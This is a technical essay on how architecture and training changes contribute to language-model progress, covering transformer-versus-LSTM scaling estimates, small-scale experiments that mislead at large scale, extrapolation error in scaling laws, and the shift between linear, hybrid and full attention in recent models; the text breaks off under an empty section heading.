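By the 6 × N × D rule, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM run about 10¹⁷. The fits cover little more than one order of magnitude of compute. The gain of 352 is roughly what the fits give for an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP, which is 100,000 times more than any LSTM in the experiment used. A transformer would need only about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match that LSTM, around 140 times the largest transformer run. The extrapolation is therefore less reliable for the LSTM than for the transformer, and anyone is unlikely to train a plain LSTM with 10²² FLOP to check it.

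Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total depends on the difference between the two exponents, which is 0.026. When they made this difference 25% larger or smaller while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An error of less than 0.007 in one exponent could therefore change the total by a factor of seven to ten. The choice of irreducible loss mattered much less.

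The reported statistical margin for the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001, but this probably understates the error. Many of the points in a fit come from the same few training curves, so they aren't independent measurements. Many also come from partway through a run, before the learning rate has finished falling. This affects both the LSTM and the transformer, so the resulting errors may partly cancel out in a comparison. The researchers expect tuning, the dataset and the irreducible loss to matter more than the fitting procedure.

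The experiment could have been unfair to the LSTM, most obviously in its tuning. Only the learning rate was tuned, with a far smaller search than the 256 configurations per size that Lourie and colleagues needed. The short trials could also have led to the wrong choice of rate, because short runs may tolerate higher learning rates than long ones, as Kaplan and colleagues note. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and say that thorough searches at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent. As a precedent, they cite plain gradient descent, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for training transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

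The LSTM also had a single layer at every size, while the transformers grew from 2 layers to 16 as they became wider. As a result, about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters were in the table that holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and only about 1.2 million were in the recurrent network that carries the context. In the largest transformer, the table held about 13 million of the 29 million parameters. The LSTM's measured exponent therefore partly reflects the effect of its bigger table, which would matter less in much larger models.

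Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs, which put more compute into the recurrent part, but these did worse than single-layer ones at every size and had a lower exponent. They cite a 2021 scaling study by Droppo and Elibol in which one layer also generally did better in small models. A deeper LSTM might still do better at some larger size, but the experiment showed no sign of this.

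The training method also put the LSTM at a disadvantage. The texts were 128 tokens long, but the error signal passed back through only 32 tokens of the LSTM at a time, a common way to save memory. The LSTM could still carry information beyond 32 tokens, but training gave it no direct signal about which information would be useful that much later. The transformer had no such limit within the text. If longer-range patterns matter more as models improve, the 32-token limit would hurt the larger LSTMs most and lower the measured exponent. Repeating the experiment with an error signal that passes through all 128 tokens would show how much of the difference the limit causes.

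Because the texts were limited to 128 tokens, Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the gain at ordinary text lengths. Kaplan and colleagues used texts eight times as long and saw the LSTM fall behind on the later tokens. If distant context is the LSTM's main problem, the shorter texts hide much of it. With texts this short, forgetting words hundreds of tokens back can't have caused the lower exponent. Either the LSTM already loses useful information over a few dozen tokens, or something else contributed, such as the shortened error signal.

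There is fairly good evidence that the gain grew within the tested range and that it had reached several tens by 2017, which agrees with the historical data. The figure of 352 is much less certain and could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Whether architecture changes the exponent

Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022 found that better architectures lowered the error without changing the scaling exponent. On their evidence, the transformer's gain over the LSTM should have stayed the same at every scale. Some of the conflict between their findings and the transformer's growing advantage comes from what they compared. Hestness and colleagues published in the year the transformer appeared, so their results mostly concern older designs. Bansal and colleagues tested an LSTM hybrid that kept half of the transformer, and they tested it on translation,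 where sentences are short and a fixed-size state loses less information.

Another reason is that both studies varied the amount of data rather than compute. The exponent for compute, α = pq/(p + q), depends on both p, the exponent for model size, and q, the exponent for data. An experiment that varies only the data, with a large enough model, measures q. Suppose two designs have the same q, but one benefits less from more parameters and so has a lower p. Its compute exponent would then also be lower. With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values of 0.34 for p and 0.28 for q, α is about 0.154. If p were 0.20, α would fall to 0.117, a larger difference than the one between the transformer and the LSTM. Nobody seems to have measured p and q separately for LSTMs in the same experiment, so this shows only that both sets of results can be right.

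The growing gains that Chen's and Tian's teams measured also suggest that architecture can change the exponent, although most modifications may well have little effect on it.

Gundlach and colleagues deliberately chose a plain LSTM and left out variants from after 2018. One of those variants, the modernised LSTM in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, beats transformers at equal compute even though it also keeps a state of fixed size. Either a fixed state is less of a limit than the comparison with the classic LSTM suggests, or a better design can use it far more efficiently. The result doesn't establish how the modernised LSTM and transformers would compare on texts much longer than those tested.

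### How much of past progress came from architecture

Ho and colleagues' factor of 22,000 means that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues' imagined series of models illustrates that when the LSTM is the baseline, rising compute alone can produce steady progress, even without a constant supply of new ideas.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies this argument to Ho and colleagues' estimate in his February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A commenter objected that the analysis could in principle tell the two effects apart, because Epoch AI's data includes many models from after 2018, trained at different times and with different amounts of compute. But the commenter conceded that time and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

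Epoch AI has since accepted, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that matter more at larger scale, which earlier estimates mostly failed to account for. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, attributes 91% of the gains by 2025 to two such changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Because gains multiply, the percentage is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. The two changes together contributed a factor of roughly 8,500, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.5.

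Byrnes estimated how much algorithms have improved beyond the transformer and the better balance. He allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for ideas they did not cover. These multiply to less than 10 for the whole period since 2018, or about 30% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving by about a factor of 4 a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some hardware progress twice. For example, if a company adapts its software to a new chip that works with less precise numbers, the saving could appear both as better hardware and as a better algorithm.

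Byrnes's estimate is rough. He writes that he has no experience of training language models, and he raised his figure from 3–5 to 10 after readers objected. One reader listed many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested and valued the Muon optimizer alone at a factor of 2. The point about untested techniques is fair, although one of the paper's authors replied that the study covers only the years up to mid-2023. The value for Muon looks too high, since careful comparisons by Wen and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues put it between 1.1 and 1.4. Another reader pointed out that small experiments could miss most of the benefit of techniques that work best at scale, and Byrnes has no good way to rule that out.

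In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a technology podcast host, and his co-author Han measured progress over the same period by experiment. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and included changes to the optimizer and other settings as well as the architecture. Because the training text varied, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text improved results as much as 12 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as 3.7 times.

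| Source | Period | Measure | Gain from model and training changes | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 3,360 | Not tested |
| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | Judgement based on published work | Under 10 | Not estimated |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.7 | 12 |

The figures in the table seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues start from the LSTM, while the other two start after the transformer had replaced it. They also measured loss on a fixed collection of text, so their figure leaves out the benefit of better text. For the years after 2018, the experiment and Byrnes's estimate both put the small-scale gain from new architectures and training methods at less than 10.

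The comparison between data and models is less certain. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. The separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times multiply to 44, but when the researchers changed both recipe and text, they measured an improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Once a model has the newer text, the newer recipe seems to add little on these benchmarks, so how large each gain looks depends on which is counted first.

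The choice of benchmarks also favours data. Most are multiple-choice questions in English, and some newer datasets owe their quality to filters designed to improve performance on such tests. However, larger experiments partly support the size of the effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the best one gave a tenfold gain, although most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

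Both shares could change with scale. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less in large models, because those models have spare capacity, and they expect some of the model changes to matter more. The balance may also be shifting over time. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025), which made the case for data earlier, describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and datasets. But Millidge saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more, including the Muon optimizer and a new form of attention from the Chinese company DeepSeek that needs less memory.

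Holding compute fixed also changes the estimate. From the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that progress from 2017 to 2025 was worth a factor of 155 with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400 if compute grew as it did historically. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer again accounts for most of the 155. Architecture's share of past progress therefore depends on the starting point and the amount of compute.

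Patel and Han add that the main value of model research may have been in making larger training runs possible, rather than in efficiency. As models, texts and computer clusters grow, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and many architectural changes are meant to prevent this. Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 leaves out most of that benefit.

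## When the better design at small scale becomes the worse one

The transformer beat the LSTM throughout the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so even a very small experiment would have shown which design was better. Small experiments mislead researchers when the ranking of two designs reverses as compute or data grows. Such crossovers happen, but some of the evidence for them is due to a weak baseline, a poor recipe for scaling up, or chance.

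### Word choice with a billion words of text

An early example is Banko and Brill's *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The two Microsoft researchers wanted to improve a grammar checker, so they trained programs to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they collected a billion words of training data without paying anyone to label it. Earlier work on the task had used fewer than a million.

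They compared four methods. Winnow and the perceptron learn a weight for each clue in the surrounding text, and naive Bayes combines the clues as probabilities. The memory-based method just counts which word appeared most often next to the same neighbouring words. A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, tested a slightly different set of methods and reports that the memory-based one was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion, probably because two neighbouring words are easy to learn from but don't contain enough information to decide the harder cases.

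The small experiments also understated the benefit of more text. When the researchers trained winnow on up to a million words, its accuracy seemed to level off. On the larger collection, accuracy kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, up to a billion words. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million.

Letting several methods vote also improved accuracy with very little training text but lowered it with the most. Methods trained on little text make different mistakes, so they can correct one another. For one pair of methods, the share of one method's errors that the other got right fell from 26% at a million words to 16% at a billion.

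Banko and Brill ran the methods without tuning them, so part of the ranking may reflect the default settings. They increased only the amount of data, while most comparisons today increase model size as well.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A better-known crossover occurred in image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried an almost unmodified transformer instead. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, for example 16 pixels wide, and processes them as if they were words. It has to learn from data how the patches relate in space.

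The researchers compared vision transformers with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, on random samples from a Google collection of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed slightly more computation. With 90 million or more, the transformer did better. A larger pair of models showed the same reversal. All these runs used the same hyperparameters, which could have favoured one design on the smaller samples. But in a separate test on ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1.3 million images, the researchers tuned the settings that limit overfitting, and the ResNets still did better.

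The ranking of vision transformers of different sizes also reversed with more training data. The large version did worse than the base version when trained on ImageNet, about as well when trained on 14 million images, and better when trained on 303 million. A laboratory with only ImageNet would have rejected the vision transformer and concluded that making it bigger was a mistake.

These reversals depended on the amount of data, not the amount of compute. When the researchers used all 303 million images and varied the compute, the vision transformers matched the ResNets' performance with two to four times less compute. Hybrids, which process the image with a convolutional network and then a transformer, performed slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets. The difference disappeared in larger models, as one would expect if the transformer can learn what convolution builds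 in.

Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks could not match vision transformers at large scale. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues objected that many of the papers behind this belief used weak baselines, typically the original ResNet. They trained the NFNet, a purely convolutional design published around the same time as the first vision transformers, on about 4 billion labelled images. They left the architecture unchanged and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate. The table compares their largest model with published vision transformers after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Compute is in core hours on the TPU-v4, a Google AI chip, and the compute figures for the transformers are Smith and colleagues' estimates.

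| Model | Type | Pretraining compute (thousand core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

With similar compute, the two types of network did equally well. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformers had trained on an earlier, smaller version of the image collection and the NFNets suit the TPU-v4 better than other chips. ImageNet may also no longer separate good models well, since all four accuracies lie within 0.3 percentage points even though one model used more than twice the compute of the others. Still, if convolution fell further behind as training grew, a clear gap should have appeared at this scale.

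*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It introduced ConvNeXt, another purely convolutional network, which competed well with the leading vision transformers on several benchmarks. Researchers had already studied many of its design choices separately but had not combined them.

Neither paper disputes that ResNets beat vision transformers on small datasets and lost to them on large ones. But that result compared two particular designs, and the ResNet was already several years old. It was weak evidence about convolution in general, because a better convolutional network removed the transformer's lead.

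### Rotary positions in a tiny model

Conversely, a technique that works in large models might look useless in small ones. Bhatti (2025), in *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints*, tested this with rotary encoding, which is now standard in large language models. He trained two three-layer transformers with about 0.4 million parameters to predict the next character in roughly a megabyte of Shakespeare. One used rotary encoding, and the other learned a separate vector for each position. The rotary model finished with a loss of 2.010 nats per character, slightly worse than the other model's 1.974.

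Bhatti's experiment is too small to support his conclusion that techniques from large models may not carry over to small ones. He trained each model once, and in the paper's main comparison, a model with learned positions and the same number of parameters had a loss of about 2.01, the same as the rotary model. The two results for the learned-position baseline therefore differ by as much as the supposed effect. He also used a single learning rate for both models.

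Gundlach and colleagues found that rotary encoding helped in another small model, but they compared it with the older sine and cosine encoding, not with learned positions. Bhatti's result could mean that rotary encoding's benefit appears only above a certain size, that it depends on longer texts, or that rotary encoding and learned positions don't really differ at his scale. Still, a laboratory that judged rotary encoding by one pair of runs this small would probably have made the mistake of dropping it.

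### Mixtures of experts

Many groups have measured mixtures of experts, but predictions of how much they help still differ. The highest estimate that Forethought cites is a 20-fold gain over a dense transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP. It comes from Krajewski and colleagues' 2024 paper on fine-grained mixtures of experts, which divide the network into many small experts. Tian and colleagues predicted only about a 7-fold gain with a hundred times as much compute.

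Chu and colleagues' results imply about a sixth of the fine-grained study's gain, at roughly three times the compute. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, so the two estimates can't describe the same design. They disagree even at sizes that researchers can test, so extrapolation is not the only problem.

"Mixture of experts" is a family of designs, and a scaling law describes only one way of making one of them larger. Researchers have to decide whether the number of experts stays fixed or grows with the model, how large each expert is, and how much text each size of model trains on. Gundlach and colleagues note that methods for increasing the number of experts have improved since 2023, the last year their study covers, and that the newer methods may make the gain depend more on scale.

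A poor scaling choice can even produce a crossover, as in Tay and colleagues' XL Switch Transformer. Someone who fitted a curve through all five of their model sizes would predict that mixtures of experts lose to dense models at large scale. Later studies suggest otherwise, but no one could have found the mistake from the five losses alone.

### The Kaplan rule for model size and data

The known error of this kind that wasted the most compute concerned how to split compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues' rule favoured larger models much more than Hoffmann and colleagues' later rule. The table uses Gundlach and colleagues' formula to show the compute-equivalent gain from switching to the newer rule, assuming Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted law is correct.

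| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.9 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

Around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules are practically equivalent. A laboratory that measured the gain only between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would see it shrink. Extending that trend to 10²³ FLOP would predict a gain of about 0.5, but the formula gives 7.3. At 10²³ FLOP, the older rule calls for a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, which is about one token for every three parameters instead of about 20 tokens per parameter.

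These figures show how much a developer would have lost by following the rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues point out that nobody knows which rule many models of the time followed, so the actual loss is uncertain.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, and Gundlach and colleagues both summarise later work on what went wrong, mainly two 2024 studies by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song. They found several causes:

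- **Parameter counting.** Kaplan and colleagues left out the table that holds a vector for each token. In a small model this table can contain a large share of all parameters, so small models looked smaller than they were.
- **Compute in the last layer.** The step that turns the network's output into a probability for every token takes up much of a small model's computation but little of a large one's, so the way researchers count it affects the fitted trend.
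- **Warm-up.** The learning rate rises gradually at the start of training. Kaplan and colleagues kept this phase at a fixed length, which uses up much more of a short run than of a long one.
- **Tuning.** The best optimizer settings change with model size, and the original experiments did not fully adjust for this.

The four errors did so much damage because they are larger in small models than in large ones, or at least differ between them. An error that raises every loss by the same proportion moves a line on a logarithmic graph up or down without changing its slope. An error that shrinks as models grow changes the slope, so the prediction gets worse the further anyone extends the line. The same problem affects a comparison of architectures if, for example, the baseline is well tuned at one size and poorly tuned at another.

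### How errors grow with distance

Even without such mistakes, ordinary measurement error becomes large over a long extrapolation. Take the invented design from earlier, which is half as efficient as the baseline at 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its gain grows as C^γ, and a laboratory has measured the growth exponent γ as 0.2 ± 0.1. Between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁵ FLOP, compute grows by a factor of 10⁸, so the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP is

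0.5 × 10^(8γ).

| Growth exponent γ | Compute at which the designs break even (FLOP) | Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 20 |
| 0.3 | 10¹⁸ | 126 |

If 0.1 is one standard error, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from just above 0 to just under 0.4, and the gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to more than 700. The measurements would then fit both a design that never catches up and one that would be the greatest improvement on record.

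Even a careful experiment can get the exponent wrong by 0.1. Suppose the laboratory compares the designs at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and each measured gain is off by about 18%, independently of the other. The exponent is the difference between the logarithms of the two gains, so its error is about 0.1. Under the law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern transformer, an 18% error in compute at these sizes corresponds to only about 0.03 nats of loss. Lourie and colleagues counted a configuration in their random searches as close to the best if it came within a margin roughly ten times as wide.

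Testing over a wider range of compute reduces the uncertainty. If the larger comparison were run at 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 10¹⁸, with the same 18% error in each gain, the uncertainty at 10²⁵ FLOP would fall from a factor of about 6 to about 1.7. Repeating the small runs would also reduce random error, but it would not correct a bias in tuning. Neither method helps if the gain stops following a power law.

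The size of the uncertainty also depends on how it is calculated. Gundlach and colleagues' range for total algorithmic progress, 485 to 35,860, spans a factor of 74 even though all the curves behind it pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. When they changed the exponent by the same amount but left the rest of the formula alone, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This wider range exaggerates the uncertainty, because most of the curves behind it no longer match the measured losses.

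### Better formulas for extrapolation

Some of the error comes from the shape of the fitted curve, and recent work has reduced this part. Because Hoffmann and colleagues' law has separate terms for model size and data, it assumes that enlarging a model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model sees. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, measured how the loss changes across several hundred training runs and found that this is wrong: increasing size and data together helps more than the two separate effects would suggest. Their formula adds one exponent, k, to the older law:

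L(N, D) = E + (A/N^p + B/D^q)^k.

With k = 1, this is the older law. Fits to the paper's two main collections of runs gave k between 0.31 and 0.45.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to smaller training runs and predicted the loss of larger ones. They used two collections of runs, Farseer from earlier work and SK-Grid, which they trained themselves. They also tried fitting the formula to a selection of runs that needed less compute, with small models trained on varying amounts of text and larger models trained on only a little. This selection used about a tenth of the compute on Farseer and a fifth on SK-Grid. The table shows the average error for runs that were larger than the fitted ones in both model size and data.

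| Collection | Runs used for the fit | Error of the older law | Error of the new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | All smaller runs | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Farseer | Cheap selection | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| SK-Grid | All smaller runs | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| SK-Grid | Cheap selection | 14.6% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large in three of the four cases and negligible in the fourth. The tests at this distance used only seven runs for Farseer and three for SK-Grid, so the exact percentages are uncertain. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements, k was much closer to 1, and the new formula was about as accurate as the old one.

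A close fit to the available runs was a poor indicator of accurate prediction. The older law explained more than 99% of the variation within the range of the full collections but still made much larger errors outside it. The two formulas also give different estimates of the irreducible loss, which for SK-Grid is 1.75 under the older formula and 1.14 under the new one. The researchers don't treat the lower value as a finding about text, because none of their runs were large enough to show where the loss levels off. So a predicted crossover that depends on the irreducible loss, like the one between pre-norm and post-norm, is no more certain than before.

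The new formula also makes it less clear how to split compute between parameters and training tokens. The best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows on Farseer but rises on SK-Grid. Ten times beyond the Farseer data, the old and new formulas give best ratios that differ by a factor of about 10. Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the ratio fixed. With a separate simple law for each ratio, the average error on the Farseer runs that used the most compute was 1.0%, compared with 0.6% for the new formula and 2.3% for the older one.

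These small errors in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Under Gundlach and colleagues' transformer law, at 10²² FLOP, an error of 5.2% in the loss corresponds to a factor of six to eight in compute, and an error of 0.7% to about 30%. Videau and colleagues also predicted the loss of one design at a time. To compare two designs, a laboratory would have to fit the formula to both, and the errors would cancel only if the formula was wrong in the same way for each. A 30% error in compute hardly matters for a gain as large as the transformer's over the LSTM, but it could hide SwiGLU's gain of 1.17 or make a useless change look just as good.

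## Weaknesses that appear only in large models

Researchers can predict a large model's loss accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do. Two designs can have the same loss in small tests but differ in an ability that small models barely have, or in one that matters for so few tokens that it hardly changes the average loss. Linear attention is the best-known example. After it passed small tests at MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, MiniMax built its large models of early 2025 around it, but dropped it later that year.

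### What small tests leave out

A test can reveal a lost ability only if the baseline has that ability. *MiniMax-01* (2025) compared ordinary full attention with a partly linear design in mixture-of-experts models with 28 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, full attention scored 4.6% and the partly linear design 6.8%. If the partly linear design had lost a tenth of the baseline's ability, its score would have been only about half a point below the baseline's, which is easy to miss. The full-attention model that MiniMax later tested for M2 scored 60.3%, so the same proportional loss would have lowered the score by about six points.

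Small errors also compound over many steps. A model that finds the right fact 99% of the time completes a chain of 20 lookups in 82% of cases. At 97% per lookup, it succeeds in only 54%. Small models fail at long chains for many other reasons, so this difference in accuracy doesn't show in their results.

Average loss can hide a missing skill in a model of any size. Suppose one token in a thousand is predictable only from a detail far back in the text. If one design gives the correct token a probability of 90% and another gives it 1%, their losses on that token are 0.1 and 4.6 nats. This difference adds only 0.0045 nats to the second design's average loss, about as much as the random variation between identical runs in the 2021 retest of transformer modifications.

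*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports on 72 models that mixed linear and full attention in different proportions, with either 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The proportion hardly affected general language modelling, but recall improved significantly with more full attention.

### How linear attention works

In ordinary attention, softmax turns the products of queries and keys into weights. Without it, the calculation is a plain product of three matrices, which can be regrouped:

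(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV).

For n tokens and vectors of length d, the left side takes about n²d operations and the right side about nd². The product KᵀV is a d × d table, however long the text is. A language model builds this table one token at a time by adding the product of each new key and value, so linear attention is a recurrent network with a fixed-size state.

To look something up, the model multiplies the table by a query, which gives a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The model retrieves a value exactly only if all the other keys are at right angles to the query, and in d dimensions at most d keys can be at right angles to one another. Once the text contains more than d items, they interfere with one another.

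Newer versions manage the table better. Lightning attention, MiniMax's version, fades old content at a fixed rate. Gated DeltaNet sets the rate according to the text, and it removes what the table holds under a key before writing a new value there:

S_new = α·S·(I − β·kkᵀ) + β·vkᵀ.

Here S is the table (transposed), α sets how much old content remains, and β sets how completely the new value v replaces the old one under key k. If β is 1 and k has length 1, a lookup with k returns exactly v. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) works the same way but lets different parts of the table fade at different rates.

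A better update rule doesn't remove the limit on space. Developers therefore build hybrids, which use linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. Other hybrids replace the linear layers with sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on a fixed number of recent tokens.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax first trained models of six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on texts of 8,192 tokens. Models with only linear attention did about as well as full-attention models on most tasks but failed to find a sentence planted in a long text. Restoring full attention in every eighth layer fixed this. At 1 billion parameters, this hybrid scored 95.7 on the planted-sentence test, while sliding-window hybrids scored 54 at most. The MiniMax hybrid also had a lower loss than full-attention models at equal compute.

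In the fitted scaling laws, the exponent was slightly smaller for the hybrid (0.0763) than for full attention (0.0798), which implies that the hybrid's compute-equivalent gain shrinks by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. But MiniMax used one learning rate for every size and design, and poor tuning could easily produce a difference that small.

The 28-billion-parameter comparison was much larger. Its models used 5 billion parameters per token and trained on a trillion tokens, so each run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The hybrid scored 49.5 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 49.3 for full attention, and it led on most of the other benchmarks. MiniMax then built a hybrid that uses 45.9 billion of its 456 billion parameters per token.

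M2, released in October 2025, has full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, who led its pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but larger ones had clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning. The team devised tests for this weakness that took less compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. They did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in even larger models. Days later, Scholak (2025) wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that Sun's post had made him wonder whether his own team, which was betting on hybrids, was about to waste a lot of compute.

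Sun's post is a valuable first-hand account but weak evidence, because it doesn't give scores for the deficits or the model size at which they appeared. Some of his reasons were also unrelated to ability. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and it lacked mature software for reusing earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats this account and adds scores for sliding-window hybrids, but not for linear ones. The table shows some of the results from before fine-tuning.

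| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Answering several queries about 128,000 tokens | 99 | 93 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 60 | 45 |

The two designs in each row are the same size, and the gap between them on the word-finding test appears as the text gets longer. Because researchers usually train small models on short texts, a weakness with long texts can look like an effect of model size. The results after fine-tuning were mixed. Raschka notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the hybrid did better than full attention on an instruction-following test and two tests of agents.

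The comparison may also have been unfair to the hybrids. MiniMax converted them from a model that had already been trained with full attention, and according to Sun, the attention patterns used for retrieval form early and hardly change afterwards. A model trained as a hybrid from the start might do better. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention once they had learnable attention sinks, which let a model give little or no weight to every token. But Sun says that MiniMax's problem had nothing to do with sinks.

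### The evidence for hybrids

The most careful large comparison comes from the research institute Ai2. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens, using roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Three quarters of its layers used Gated DeltaNet. The model reached the same loss as Olmo 3, Ai2's earlier transformer, with 35% fewer tokens, and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both models were adapted to long texts in the same way.

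However, three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 use sliding-window attention. The experiment therefore shows that linear layers can be better than sliding-window layers. It doesn't show whether a hybrid matches a model with full attention in every layer, so it doesn't contradict MiniMax's published scores.

Merrill and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The fits predicted the hybrid's loss at 7 billion parameters to within 0.3%. They also imply that the saving in tokens grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but that growth is uncertain. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's predicted loss was 0.042 nats lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

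Other companies have gone further without publishing such a close comparison. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) lists 20 KDA layers and 7 full-attention layers in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from July 2026, follows the same basic design, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a similar mix of layers. Alibaba switched to hybrids with Qwen3-Next and has kept linear layers in several later Qwen versions.

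*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the attention designs of eleven leading open models as of 22 September 2026. Five models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three Qwen models) have linear attention layers. Four rely mainly on sparse or compressed attention, one mixes sliding-window and full attention, and one, K2-Horizon, uses full attention throughout. All eleven keep some way of retrieving individual tokens. Tan and colleagues work at Alibaba, but the list is based on public documentation. They warn that a model's high ranking doesn't show that its attention design caused it.

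MiniMax has since switched to sparse attention, which its M3 model uses in 57 of 60 layers. Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens but looks up only the blocks that seem relevant, so it can still retrieve details exactly. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that it performed on par with full attention in a model with 109 billion parameters and cut attention compute per token 28-fold at a context length of a million tokens. But MiniMax had also reported parity for its linear hybrid at 28 billion parameters, so this result alone doesn't guarantee parity in a larger model.

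So a linear hybrid can work in a very large model, and the dispute is about how much it weakens the model's abilities. MiniMax's failure may have had more to do with its particular hybrid than with linear hybrids in general. It had seven linear layers for each full one and a fixed rate of fading, whereas *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* recommends three to six linear layers per full one, with selective gating. Kimi K3 and most of the Qwen hybrids on the list use three. Training loss is a poor guide to choosing this ratio. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted scaling laws to training loss and found that seven linear layers per full one did well at high compute, but a law fitted to average loss could easily miss a decline in recall.

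### Whether the ranking of linear designs holds

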